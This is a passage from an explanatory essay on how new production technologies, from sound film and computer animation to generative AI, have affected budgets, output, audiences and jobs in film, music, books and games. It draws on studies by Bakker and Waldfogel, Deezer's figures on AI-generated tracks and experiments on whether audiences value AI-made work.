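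The release date limited how much rendering Pixar could do, and it used the time it had. Running continuously, 20,000 processors would need about seven months for the 100 million hours of rendering on *Monsters University*, and *Toy Story*'s 117 workstations would need about nine months for its 800,000 hours. The *Monsters University* crew counted the characters' hairs and looked for ways to get the same effect with fewer, because otherwise they could not have rendered the film in time.

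Film-makers can use the labour a new tool saves to make a more complicated film, as they did on *Coco*. Artists had once placed and adjusted lights individually, but new software let them handle lights in groups. They then lit the film's city of the dead with 7 million lights, AIwire (2018) reports. The software saved an enormous amount of work per light, but nobody would have tried to light the city this way by hand, so multiplying that saving by 7 million would not show how much money was saved. Richer pictures also require work from artists, who have to design the fur, cloth and crowds that the computers render.

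Pixar's new renderer for *Toy Story 5* (2026) produced full-frame previews nine times faster when it used ordinary processors and graphics chips together, according to VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology*. An artist who waits less for each preview can finish more shots in a day, so the renderer could save labour, but Blinn's law suggests that directors will ask for more revisions instead.

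### Why studios outspend one another

Blinn's law describes how artists use faster computers, but not why studio owners pay for the result. A studio could have continued to make films as detailed as *Toy Story* and kept the savings. The economist John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs is one explanation for why few did.

Bakker (2012) argues in *Sunk costs and the dynamics of creative industries* that new technology has greatly lowered the unavoidable costs of making a film, record or book since the 1950s, but that companies have bid up the costs they can control in what he calls quality races. Both are sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it leaves the business. The unavoidable ones, such as a film-maker's camera, are called exogenous, and those a company can control, such as film budgets and advertising, are called endogenous.

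Bakker illustrates the incentive with a silent-era cinema that has 700 seats and fixed costs of $500 a week. It can sell 39,200 spectator-hours a week at five cents each. The owner can rent an expensive film that will fill every seat, or one that cost half as much to make and will fill half of them.

| Per week | Expensive film | Cheap film |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket sales | $1,960 | $980 |
| Cinema's fixed costs | $500 | $500 |
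| Film rental | $1,200 | $220 |
| Cinema's profit | $260 | $260 |

If the expensive film rents for $1,200, the owner will pay no more than $220 for the cheap one. At $600, half the price for half the audience, the cinema would lose $120 a week. The expensive film cost twice as much to make but therefore earns more than five times as much in rentals. Even if the expensive film didn't exist, the owner would pay at most $480 for the cheap one. A studio that uses a new tool to cut its budget while its rivals use it to improve their pictures risks earning the cheap film's low rentals.

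The example assumes that doubling a film's budget doubles its audience, which was not always even roughly true. Bakker finds short spending races over newsreels, cartoons and colour films, which ended once more spending no longer sold more tickets. The race over feature films, which began in America in the mid-1910s, did not end this way. European companies, which had at times supplied half of the American market, could not take part during the First World War, and by 1920 their films had almost disappeared from America, according to Bakker's earlier study. Hollywood began another race in the 1970s with heavily advertised blockbusters such as *Jaws*.

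The main driver in Sutton's theory is market size. When more people can buy a film, each improvement in quality earns more but costs the same to make. Companies therefore spend more per film, which can leave less room for newcomers even in a larger market. The record since the Second World War fits this theory. Bakker's *How Hollywood survived* finds that between 1948 and 2018 the real market for Hollywood features grew fifteenfold and real spending on production grew fivefold, while the variety of films fell by 30 per cent. If variety means the number of films, spending per film rose about sevenfold. Bakker argues that the theory explains this period better than collusion or the advantages of large distributors.

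Production spending grew more slowly than the market, so studios spent about a third as much on production for each dollar of sales in 2018 as in 1948. In that sense production became cheaper for the companies, although the cost per film did not fall.

Television and video also helped studios recover large budgets by letting them charge keen viewers more than casual ones. A typical Hollywood film of the 1990s earned $5.50 from each cinema viewing and 15 cents from each viewing on free television. It earned about $199 million in total, and Bakker estimates that charging every viewer the same price would have brought in only $107 million. That would have supported a much smaller budget, whatever tools the studio used.

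Some of the additional money went to higher pay. Until the late 1940s, studios held down stars' pay by colluding and by signing actors to seven-year contracts. Once those arrangements ended, stars' pay rose sharply. Baumol's cost disease would also have raised budgets, since crews' wages had to keep up with those in other industries. A quadrupled budget therefore doesn't prove that a film took four times as much work.

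### Recorded music became almost free to make

Recording costs followed a different pattern. Professional-quality recordings have no standard price, but the prices of well-known equipment and the costs of recording well-known albums give a rough idea of the trend. Around 1980, a professional studio with a 24-track tape machine and a large mixing desk cost well over $100,000 to equip. Fleetwood Mac's *Tusk* (1979) reportedly cost more than $1 million to record, or over $4 million in 2024 dollars.

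Cheaper equipment was already good enough for some music. Bruce Springsteen recorded *Nebraska* (1982) at home on a four-track cassette machine that sold for roughly $1,000. In 1992 Alesis released the ADAT, an eight-track digital recorder, for $3,995, or about $8,900 in 2024 dollars. In 2004 Apple began including its recording program GarageBand with new computers, so anyone buying a Mac got a multitrack recorder at no extra cost. Billie Eilish and her brother made most of her first album in his bedroom, and it won the Grammy for album of the year in 2020.

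These examples show how much the price of the cheapest acceptable recording fell, not what a typical album costs. Musicians still need time, instruments and usually a decent microphone. Record companies also kept spending. In 2016 their trade body, IFPI, estimated that launching a new act in a major market cost between $500,000 and $2 million, including $150,000 to $500,000 for recording. Marketing and promotion could cost more than the recording.

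Bakker dates the music industry's own quality race to the 1950s, when companies began to spend heavily on finding and promoting popular acts. Real sales per newly registered copyright rose almost fourfold between 1955 and 1970. Home recording did not end the race, because much of the money went into choosing and selling acts, and good recording equipment does not make an act famous.

### When should a saving survive?

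Bakker attributes the difference between film and music to how audiences compare works. Most people who like blockbusters agree that better effects make a better film, so a film with poor effects loses viewers to its rivals. Economists call this vertical differentiation. Musical taste is more horizontal, meaning that listeners prefer different kinds of music. A pop fan who never listens to opera will not switch because the opera has a better orchestra. A low-budget record can survive by suiting a particular taste, and spending ten times as much on it may make no difference that its listeners would notice.

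Better tools should therefore raise budgets when audiences agree on what makes a production better, more money can improve it, and a larger audience is available to pay for the improvement. Costs should fall when tastes vary widely or when audiences stop noticing extra spending. Productions for small audiences also need cheap distribution. The cinema in Bakker's example had to sell 10,000 spectator-hours a week to cover its own costs, so it could not afford to show a film with a tiny audience even if the film was free. Television lowered that threshold, and the internet lowered it much further.

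Both patterns can occur in one industry. Film has expensive blockbusters and a second market of cheap films that each draw a small audience, and cheaper cameras and software help the second market most. A small Latvian-led team used free software to make the computer-animated film *Flow* for about $4 million, less than a fiftieth of the budget of *Ralph Breaks the Internet* in constant dollars. *Flow* won the Academy Award for best animated feature in 2025.

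A producer is also likely to keep the saving when revenue is fixed or falling. Disney cut costs on *Dalmatians* after *Sleeping Beauty* lost money. Television composers replaced violins with synthesizers because they received the same fee either way under a package deal, and few viewers would have changed channels because six violins were missing. In these cases nobody expected extra quality to attract a larger audience.

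### What have AI-assisted productions cost?

By July 2026 Hollywood companies were openly forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology in productions, according to *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (Agence France-Presse, published in The Citizen, 2026). Most figures for particular productions come from the companies and film-makers who made them, and they rarely include a full budget.

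| Production | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta*, one sequence (2025) | Ten times faster than usual methods | Netflix |
| Kalshi television advertisement (2025) | About $2,000 | Its director |
| Coca-Cola Christmas advertisement (2025) | About 100 people, one month | Coca-Cola |
| *Critterz*, animated feature | Under $30 million, nine months (planned) | Its producers |

In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that generative AI had helped to create a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires for the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta*. He said the shot was finished ten times faster than it would have been with conventional effects tools, and that the series could not have afforded it by conventional means. If so, the producers still spent about what they could afford, and AI gave them an extra shot rather than a cheaper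 series, much as Disney's new tools had given it the spotted dogs in *One Hundred and One Dalmatians*. Sarandos gave a speed for one task but no cost for the shot or the series, and he had an incentive to impress investors.

The clearest reported saving comes from advertising. In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi showed a 30-second AI-generated advertisement during the NBA finals. Its director, PJ Accetturo, said it took him two or three days and cost about $2,000, which was 95 per cent cheaper than a conventional advertisement. He generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones. Like some home recordings, the advertisement was good enough for its purpose. It was a string of absurd scenes, so viewers were unlikely to mind if a face or a street looked slightly wrong.

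Coca-Cola told the Wall Street Journal that its 2025 Christmas commercial took about a month to make, compared with a year for a conventional one. It said about 100 people worked on the commercial, roughly as many as before. Five AI specialists worked through more than 70,000 video clips. This looks like Blinn's law again, with the makers trying thousands more clips because each was easy to produce. Even so, 100 people working for a month is much less labour than 100 working for a year, if they worked full time in both cases. Coca-Cola did not disclose the cost, so the schedule is the only evidence of a saving.

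*Critterz* is a more direct test for film because it is an animated feature. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the film's producers planned to make it for less than $30 million in about nine months instead of three years, in time for the Cannes festival in May 2026. OpenAI agreed to supply its tools and computing power. Human artists would draw sketches for the software to work from, and human actors would voice the characters.

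These were targets, and companies that wanted to promote the film announced them before it existed. A budget is also hard to interpret when a backer provides computing that another studio would have to pay for. $30 million is low only by the standards of the big American studios. It is half of what *Toy Story* cost in constant dollars, but about seven times the budget of *Flow*. A finished *Critterz* at that price would show that AI can help make a fairly cheap feature, which film-makers could already do, but it would not show that Disney could make its films for a seventh of the money.

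Studio budgets would fall if AI made every film look so good that audiences could no longer tell a $30 million film from a $200 million one. The race over effects would then end, as the races over newsreels and colour film did. Studios might still compete by hiring bigger stars or buying more advertising, as record companies do. David Ellison's plan to cut $6 billion a year at Skydance depends on the company keeping the savings to help pay its debts. That will be easier if rival studios also have debts to pay. If rivals spend their savings on better films, Skydance may have to do the same.

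## Did output multiply, and did audiences follow?

New tools can also make works so cheap to produce that people make many more of them. Rob Jonas, chief executive of the entertainment data company Luminate, thinks AI is already doing this to music. In his introduction to Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026), he calls protecting human creation "in a world of infinite content" the industry's most vital challenge. The streaming service Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 54 per cent thought AI would lead to more low-quality, generic-sounding music on streaming services (Wendel, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 2026).

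### Films, series and songs

American companies released fewer features after sound arrived, down from 668 in 1927 to 507 in 1933, though the Depression may account for the fall. Disney had already sped up to about one animated feature a year by the mid-1990s, when its artists still drew by hand. Computer-animated features then took so many people that even a large studio could finish only a few a year.

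The number of films grew much faster once film-makers had cheap digital cameras and could release their work online. *Cinematic Explosion* (Waldfogel, 2015) reports that Americans made a few hundred films in 1980, about 2,000 a year just before 2000 and nearly 7,000 in 2012. Cinema releases rose only from about 200 a year to 600, and the major studios never released many more than 250 a year.

These totals come from IMDb, which may list recent films more completely than older ones. As a check, Waldfogel counted submissions to the Sundance Film Festival, which charges a fee, and found that they rose by 57 per cent between 2004 and 2008. The growth therefore seems real, but many of the films hardly reached the public. Of roughly 6,000 made in 2010, 534 played in cinemas, and Amazon was selling 1,230 in late 2013, although it accepted films more readily than other services.

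Television series multiplied for a different reason. The channel FX counted scripted series on American television and streaming services every year:

| Year | Scripted series |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 210 |
| 2015 | Over 400 |
| 2019 | 532 |
| 2020 | 493 |
| 2021 | 559 |
| 2022 | 600 |
| 2023 | 516 |

According to Michigan Public (2022), John Landgraf, who ran FX, told critics in 2015 that there was "simply too much television" and predicted that the number of shows would peak that year or the next. It instead rose by about 50%. The pandemic interrupted the growth in 2020, but TheWrap's *‘Peak TV’ Still Peaking* reported a new record a year later. The lasting decline began in 2023, according to Next TV's *FX's John Landgraf*.

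Axios' *"Peak TV" reaches its end as scripted shows fall for first time* (2024) points out that studios had already started cutting their spending in 2022, before writers and actors went on strike for much of 2023. The studios had been spending heavily to win streaming subscribers, and several did not expect their services to break even until 2024 or 2025. The boom therefore owed more to investors' willingness to fund losses than to cheaper tools.

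It has not returned since. Luminate's wider count, which includes unscripted shows, fell from 1,695 premieres in 2022 to 1,122 in 2025, according to Cancelled Sci Fi's *As the Number of Original Shows on Television Continues to Drop* (2026). If AI had made series cheaper to produce by 2025, the savings were too small to offset the cuts.

Output has grown most in recorded music. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, according to Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*. Spotify added nearly a million songs in 2017. By 2025, streaming services were receiving 106,000 new tracks a day, or about 39 million a year.

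These figures don't form a single series. Luminate counts recording codes, and a remix or live version of a song has its own code. The codes date only from the 1980s, so they can't provide a matching total for the vinyl era. By Luminate's count, all the growth from 2024 to 2025 came from independent musicians and companies. The three major record groups and their distributors delivered fewer new tracks, falling from about 7,900 a day to about 4,000, and their share of the total fell from 8 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

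### Why more attempts can yield more hits

Waldfogel argues that we underestimate the additional works if we think of them as the ones nobody wanted to pay for, because companies are bad at predicting what audiences will like.

Suppose record companies can afford to make 100 albums a year, and ten become hits. Costs then fall, and musicians make 300. If the companies could predict sales perfectly, they would already have been making the 100 best sellers, so the 200 additional albums would all sell less than those and include no hits. But if the companies were choosing at random, the additional albums would sell as well on average as the first 100 and include 20 more hits.

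*Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) estimates where real industries lie between these extremes. Waldfogel built statistical forecasts of each work's popularity using only what its makers knew beforehand, such as its genre and the cast's experience. He measured the popularity of films and series by how many IMDb users rated them. The forecasts explained 57 per cent of the variation in popularity among films, but only 11 per cent among television series.

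He then assumed that, without digital technology, companies would have made only the 250 most promising films and 100 most promising series a year. The remaining films received about 10 per cent of the ratings for films released in 2016, and the remaining series received about half of the ratings for series released in 2015. The remaining films drew almost four times as many ratings as they would have if they had all been the year's least popular films. The ratio was about 13 for series, and roughly 20 in an earlier study of music.

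This is good evidence that companies used to turn down works audiences would have liked, but weaker evidence that audiences grew. A person who watches the 101st series might otherwise have watched one of the first 100, and Waldfogel's simple calculation leaves out this substitution. So a half share for the additional series doesn't mean people watched twice as much television.

### Did the best works get better?

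People who watch no more than before still gain if they can choose something better. Waldfogel used critics' scores and television schedules to test this for films.

Waldfogel counted the films that scored at least 87 out of 100 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and found about 35 a year in the late 1990s and about 80 a year after 2003. Independent films accounted for most of the increase. They made up a third of the site's best films of the 1980s and at least 80 per cent of those released after 2000.

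"Independent" here covers any film without one of eight big companies among its producers. This broad definition would include *The Hunger Games*, an expensive 2012 hit from the studio Lionsgate. The number of critics online had also grown, and their standards may have changed.

The second test accounts for channels showing a film less as it ages. Waldfogel estimated the usual decline, then looked for release years whose films were shown more often than their age would predict. After adjusting for age, channels showed the films of 2000 about 2.7 times as often as those of 1990. But there were many more films from 2000 to choose from, and some may have been cheap to broadcast. The result shows that the films of 2000 were more useful to broadcasters as a group, not that viewers liked each one more.

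Waldfogel had already used a similar method for music, with sales and airplay instead of television schedules. Revenue from recordings collapsed after file sharing began, yet *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* cites evidence that the quality of new music did not decline. Together the studies are good evidence that cheap production gave audiences better choices, though they don't show precisely how much better.

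### Nobody got more hours

Americans had plenty of leisure time when cinema spread, and the average person's time spent on paid entertainment rose sixteenfold between 1900 and 1938. Today, the supply of music is growing faster than listening. In 2025, the number of tracks on streaming services rose by 18 per cent and the number of plays by 9.6 per cent, so the average track was played about 7 per cent less.

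*Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026) reports that music streams grew by about 12 per cent worldwide in the first half of 2026, but by only 5 per cent in the United States. The faster growth elsewhere probably comes more from new listeners than from people listening for longer.

New songs also compete with old ones, which stay in the catalogue. In 2025 Americans' plays of music less than 18 months old fell by 1.6 per cent from 2024, although services received 7 per cent more new tracks a day. The reverse happened in television, where UCLA (2025) reports that most streaming services made fewer programmes in 2024, yet people watched them more.

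The next table uses Luminate's figures for 2025 to show how unevenly tracks share the world's 5.1 trillion streams.

| Streams in the year | Tracks | Share of tracks | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 million | 22% | 0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 169 million | 67% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 29 million | 11% | Under a third |
| Over 1 million | 554,000 | 0.2% | Over two-thirds |

Luminate doesn't give an exact share of streams for every band, but the limits can be calculated from the number of tracks in each. For example, the 169 million tracks in the second row had at most 48 billion streams in total. Nearly nine-tenths of all tracks account for less than 1 per cent of listening. Superstar theory predicts this kind of concentration when anybody can hear the most popular performer.

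### Ninety thousand AI tracks a day

Deezer is the best live test of the abundance forecast, because it tries to detect every fully AI-generated track. Its figures since September 2025 come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* and, for October 2026, from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of new tracks |
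|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The number of AI tracks tripled in about a year, so the content claim has come true for songs. The AI tracks seem to have added to other music instead of replacing it, since the January and April figures imply that Deezer was receiving about 95,000 non-AI tracks a day in both months.

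Listeners have not followed. AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and many of those streams come from automated accounts that fraudsters use to collect royalties on tracks they upload. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same was true in 2026, people's listening to AI music made up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

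Comparing AI music's half of uploads with its 1 to 3 per cent of streams still understates its popularity, because nearly all AI tracks are new and most listening goes to older songs. In the United States, music less than 18 months old gets about 24 per cent of streams. If the same held at Deezer, AI tracks would have between 4 and 13 per cent of the streams of new music, including fraudulent streams. That share is well below their share of uploads but not negligible.

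Deezer also holds the figure down by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations and editors' playlists. They might spread further on another service. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one AI track in their libraries, although 74 per cent of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. One track may mean very little listening, but people evidently don't avoid AI music by ear. In a 2025 test with two AI songs and one human song, 97 per cent of people could not tell them apart.

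A few AI songs have become hits, as Waldfogel's argument would predict. Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, reached the top 30 of an American radio chart in 2025 and reportedly earned a $3 million advance. But most AI songs have little value to listeners. In July 2026 Deezer announced plans to delete tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). Anyone who later counts the songs on Deezer will have to allow for these deletions.

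Video is harder to judge because the counts of television shows do not separate those made with AI, and they leave out sites such as YouTube, where releasing an AI video costs almost nothing. The counts rule out a boom in professional series up to the end of 2025, but they do not measure how many AI videos people make or watch.

### More books, fewer readers for each

Books provide more detailed evidence of what happens when AI multiplies works. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, according to the NBER paper *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. But American copyright registrations for books and similar works hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, because people who publish their own e-books often don't register them.

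Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, explain why this differs from the arrival of cheap cameras. AI increases the number of attempts, but it can also change how good the typical attempt is. If quality follows a bell curve, the number of works above a given standard is:

number above standard t = N × [1 − Φ((t − μ) ÷ σ)]

N is the number of works, μ their average quality and σ the spread of quality. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table shows an invented example in which the number of works triples. It gives quality as the distance from the old average, in units of the spread.

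| Standard | 10,000 works | 30,000 works, same average | 30,000 works, average 0.4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 1,587 | 4,760 | 2,423 |
| 2 (very good) | 228 | 683 | 246 |
| 3 (exceptional) | 13 | 40 | 10 |

If average quality drops by a fairly small amount, there are many more good works, barely more very good ones, and slightly fewer exceptional ones.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured each book's use by its number of Amazon ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Average use fell as releases multiplied. Among each month's new books in a category, the top 100 were used about as much as before, and the next thousand were used more. These changes were larger in categories where releases had grown faster, which suggests that AI caused them.

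The estimated benefit to readers has shrunk with each version of the study. In January 2026 the economists forecast that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. A later version put the gain from AI books in 2025 at 7 per cent. The current one, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain only as modest. The long-run forecast could still come true despite the small gain in 2025, but so far the value to readers has grown much less than the number of books, which has tripled.

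It is less clear whether AI books hurt other authors. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were already publishing before the boom have kept up their output of books written without AI. But Krass, writing for MIT, describes research that found AI books took revenue and top sales ranks from others through sheer volume. Both can be true, since an author may publish as many books as before and earn less from them. The damage went further in pictures. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a study of a large online image marketplace where AI increased variety but sharply reduced the output of images made without it.

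### Does more work get paid?

A streaming service divides a pool of subscription and advertising money among the tracks people play. The pool grows when more people subscribe or pay higher prices, but uploading more songs does not enlarge it. A new song that attracts listeners therefore mostly takes money from other songs, unless it persuades someone to subscribe.

Waldfogel (2022) finds that the number of self-employed Americans in the arts, film, sound recording and publishing doubled between 1997 and 2016, from about half a million to a million. The figures come from tax records and cover people who took in at least $1,000 a year. After adjusting for inflation, their total earnings rose from $16 billion to $24 billion, but their average earnings fell from about $30,000 to $24,000.

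On those figures, the number of people grew by half a million while total earnings grew by $8 billion, or $16,000 for each additional person. Established artists did not necessarily lose money. In a separate household survey, earnings held steady in the middle and at the top of creative occupations and fell only at the bottom. Many newcomers may have been working part-time and earning a little from a hobby, which would lower average earnings without making anyone poorer.

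Payroll jobs grew far less than the number of works. The number of films made each year more than tripled between the late 1990s and 2012, but employment in American film and video production rose by only 18 per cent between 2002 and 2017. Sound recording companies cut their staff by about a quarter between 2002 and 2017, while the number of new songs multiplied. Individuals and small groups made most of the new films and songs, so each work needed far less paid labour than a studio production.

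AI reduces that labour further. If each of Deezer's 90,000 daily AI tracks took someone ten minutes to generate and upload, they would take 15,000 hours of work a day, or about 1,900 people working eight-hour shifts. Much of that work would go into fraud, and most of the other tracks would have no listeners.

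## How does generative AI differ from the earlier technologies?

Generative AI can write, play and sing a song, so anyone can make one in minutes. No earlier machine did all three. If differences like this one matter for jobs, the history of sound film, synthesizers and computer animation is a weaker guide to what generative AI will do.

| | Sound film | Synthesizers and drum machines | Computer animation | Generative AI |
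|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Replays a performance | Plays what a musician programs | Computes pictures of models that artists build | Can imitate a performer, help a maker or produce a whole work |
| Jobs it reached first | Cinema musicians | Drummers, jingle players, string sections | Clean-up artists, hand-drawn animators | Artists, writers, musicians, voice actors, office staff |
| Whose work it contains | Performers whom studios paid | A few players, in the case of samples | Nobody's | Huge numbers of existing works, often without permission |
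| New jobs | Sound engineers | Drum programmers | Modellers, riggers, lighting artists | Writing prompts, choosing and correcting results |

### Can it make the whole work?

In 2024 the animator Zach Mulligan noted that his colleagues were arguing over whether AI is a tool and whether it will eliminate jobs, according to Fantasy/Animation's *Animation vs Automation*. Both can be true. The synthesizer was a tool that took work from violinists, though somebody still had to play or program it.

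In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether AI needs such a person. They paid Americans to design small computer games with an AI coding agent. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent the agent three rounds of requests, trying out the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model sent the same agent a single message about the same plain game and could not try the result. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each new game instead of the plain one.

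Players offered an average of 47 cents for the games AI designed alone and 37 cents for those people designed. A second study recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals, and AI outperformed them too, though by less. Players also rated the AI's games as more creative. The AI's messages were much longer, at 235 words compared with 89 for all of a professional's messages about a game, so AI may have done better partly by suggesting more ideas.

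Players spent only about a minute on each game, whereas a film has to stay coherent for an hour or more. In *Making an 11-minute animated short using AI exposed serious creative limits*, Dean (2026) reports what AI still could not do when Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica used it to animate *Don Quixote*. The software company Autodesk had similar trouble with its own film, as Dean describes in *Autodesk's own AI film has a continuity error nobody could prompt away* (2026).

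Most film workers who use AI treat it as an assistant. For *AI skills in film and television production*, Lees and Byrne (2026) surveyed 131 people in British live-action production between January and May 2026 and interviewed 20 of them. An assistant editor used AI to make placeholder sounds and graphics. A concept artist pasted generated images into paintings as if they were stock photographs. Survey respondents mentioned general chatbots and similar tools 52 times and specialised tools 22 times.

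### How many jobs does it reach, and how fast?

Generative AI affects many occupations at once, including some outside the arts, whereas sound film replaced musicians but not costume makers, and the drum machine did not threaten oboists. This matters because displaced workers need other jobs. When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, offices and restaurants hired the young women who would once have become operators. An illustrator who looks for office work today may find that AI has reduced the demand for it too. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research finding that the share of American workers using AI in their jobs doubled to 40 per cent between 2023 and 2025. That is a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet, although workers who use AI do not necessarily lose work to it.

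Within film, the use of generative AI is more uneven. Lees and Byrne found that art departments were among the most frequent users, while people in props, sound recording and camera crews saw little use for it. Production accountants wanted to use it for routine tasks, but companies were worried about their confidential data.

AI has not spread especially fast on film sets either. Sound equipment reached 60 per cent of American cinemas in less than three and a half years. More than three years after the release of ChatGPT, only 14 per cent of the British film workers in the survey used AI frequently or always, and 65 per cent used it rarely or never. The survey had 131 respondents, who were not a random sample, so its percentages could easily be out by eight points or more. The comparison is also inexact because the survey measured how often people used AI, while the cinema figure measured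 how many cinemas had sound equipment.

AI could still spread much faster than sound did, because a studio doesn't have to wire a building to use it. It has spread quickly in music, where people can use it without an employer's permission, and AI tracks now make up about half of Deezer's uploads. Slow adoption would offer little reassurance either, since Washington's cinemas showed sound films, in some cases for two years or more, and then dismissed their musicians.

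### Does it matter whose work it learned from?

The closest precedent for AI training is sampling. The LM-1 drum machine played samples of Art Wood's drumming and competed with other drummers, but Wood knowingly recorded those samples, and the machine contained only his drumming. An AI music model learns from an enormous number of recordings, and the people who made them usually had no say in whether they were used.

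Owners of recordings have bargaining power with AI companies that drummers never had with the makers of drum machines. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists 15 deals between music companies and AI developers, 10 of which include licences for training. Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against the song generator Udio, and Warner settled with its rival Suno. Both generators must retrain their models on licensed music alone, which could make their songs worse. Udio will stop users from downloading songs, and Suno will limit downloads to paying subscribers, who will pay extra for downloads above a cap. These limits could slow the flood of AI tracks on other services.

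They will do less for session musicians. The record companies own most of the recordings, and a model trained with the companies' permission can replace a guitarist just as well as one trained without it. Film crews have even less to bargain with. The big studios have sued AI companies for copying their characters but not for training on their films, although the Writers Guild asked them to. Most of the studios' own AI deals are for using the tools in production.

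### Will AI do the new jobs too?

Computer animation eliminated inking and clean-up but needed people to build characters and light scenes. It kept improving for decades, but mostly in ways that helped those people make more elaborate pictures. Background painters who learned lighting therefore had time to build new careers.

A video generator can produce a finished shot without anyone building a character or placing a light, much as computer animation made inking unnecessary. Other AI tools generate three-dimensional models. If the tools become good enough, a lighting artist in 2026 could be in the position of a clean-up artist in 1998, who had plenty of work but whose skill would soon be in much less demand. Retraining is also riskier, because AI may be able to do the new job before the worker has learned it.

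The continuity error in Autodesk's film is one reason to doubt this. A digital model of a character keeps the same nose in every shot because the software reuses the model, while an AI video generator has to draw the nose again. In August 2026 Autodesk added a 3D editor to its AI video tool so that film-makers could direct the cameras and characters (Dean, 2026, *Autodesk Flow Studio solves AI video's biggest challenge*). If film-makers need that much control, they will need people who understand models and lights, though perhaps fewer of them. Autodesk sells 3D software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Nobody seems to have measured how much modelling or lighting work AI had taken over by 2026.

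There is better evidence about prompting, the new job that AI seemed to create. Some session drummers kept working by programming drum machines, and artists might hope to keep working by directing AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the human designers' job was to direct AI, and AI did it better. Even people who had just watched the AI design a game made less valuable games than it did. Yet before seeing the AI's idea, professionals had predicted that its game would sell for 17 cents less than their own.

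### How much comfort is there in the past?

One reassuring argument is that people who predict ruin from generative AI are probably repeating an old mistake. People also predicted ruin from sound film, synthesizers and computer animation, and each time the industry ended up with at least as much work. Hours of work in American entertainment grew between 1900 and 1938, the number of musicians rose in the 1980s, and the Los Angeles animators' union grew after 1989.

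But there are very few cases. If each new technology had a one in three chance of wrecking employment in its industry, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of four did so ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2). The four or so actual cases were also not independent, since they all happened in a country that was getting much richer.

The cases also look better or worse depending on how one defines an industry. Work grew until 1938 in cinema and live entertainment combined, but hours in live entertainment alone fell by 74 per cent. People tend to tell the story of industries that still exist and workers who adapted. For example, reporters who interviewed session drummers about adapting mostly met those who had done so.

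New jobs can also come too late for the people who lost the old ones. Animation work in Los Angeles shrank after the strike of 1982 and boomed in the mid-1990s. A painter who was 50 when the work went to Asia would have been over 60 by the time of the boom, and the studios wanted different skills. Growth in an industry's total employment is therefore poor reassurance for the people who work there now, although none of this shows that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

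### Why AI's ability does not settle the matter

Others think the past is irrelevant. They argue that earlier machines always left some work that people did better, and people moved into it. Once AI designs better games than professional designers, they say, people will have no such work left to move into. If so, growth in demand would not save jobs either.

AI's ability to do a job doesn't prove that it will get the job. Machines have outplayed chess masters for decades, and people still watch humans play. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that listeners are turning to human musicians in the same way. Chess fans watch a contest between two people, so the comparison works best for performers whom audiences follow by name. It works less well for a violinist on a television soundtrack, whom few viewers could name.

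Experiments can change only a work's label to test whether audiences care who made it. In music, people's stated preferences differ sharply from their reactions to songs. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of people prefer human-made music in the abstract. Within a minute of hearing a song, however, they rated it just as highly with an AI label as with a human one. They were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it with the AI label. The pattern was similar in 1930, when three million people sent the American Federation of Musicians coupons supporting live music while cinema attendance reached a record.

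Experiments involving money conflict on whether people value work less when they know AI made it. In a 2024 experiment, reported in *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested 1,248 German-speaking listeners, most of whom could not tell AI songs from human ones. Without labels, they slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them as for human ones. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI*, the economists explain that disclosure lowered both listeners' enjoyment and the price they would pay, mainly among pop fans. In a more recent experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, players would pay 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Perhaps people care more about who sings a love song than about who designs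 a simple game.

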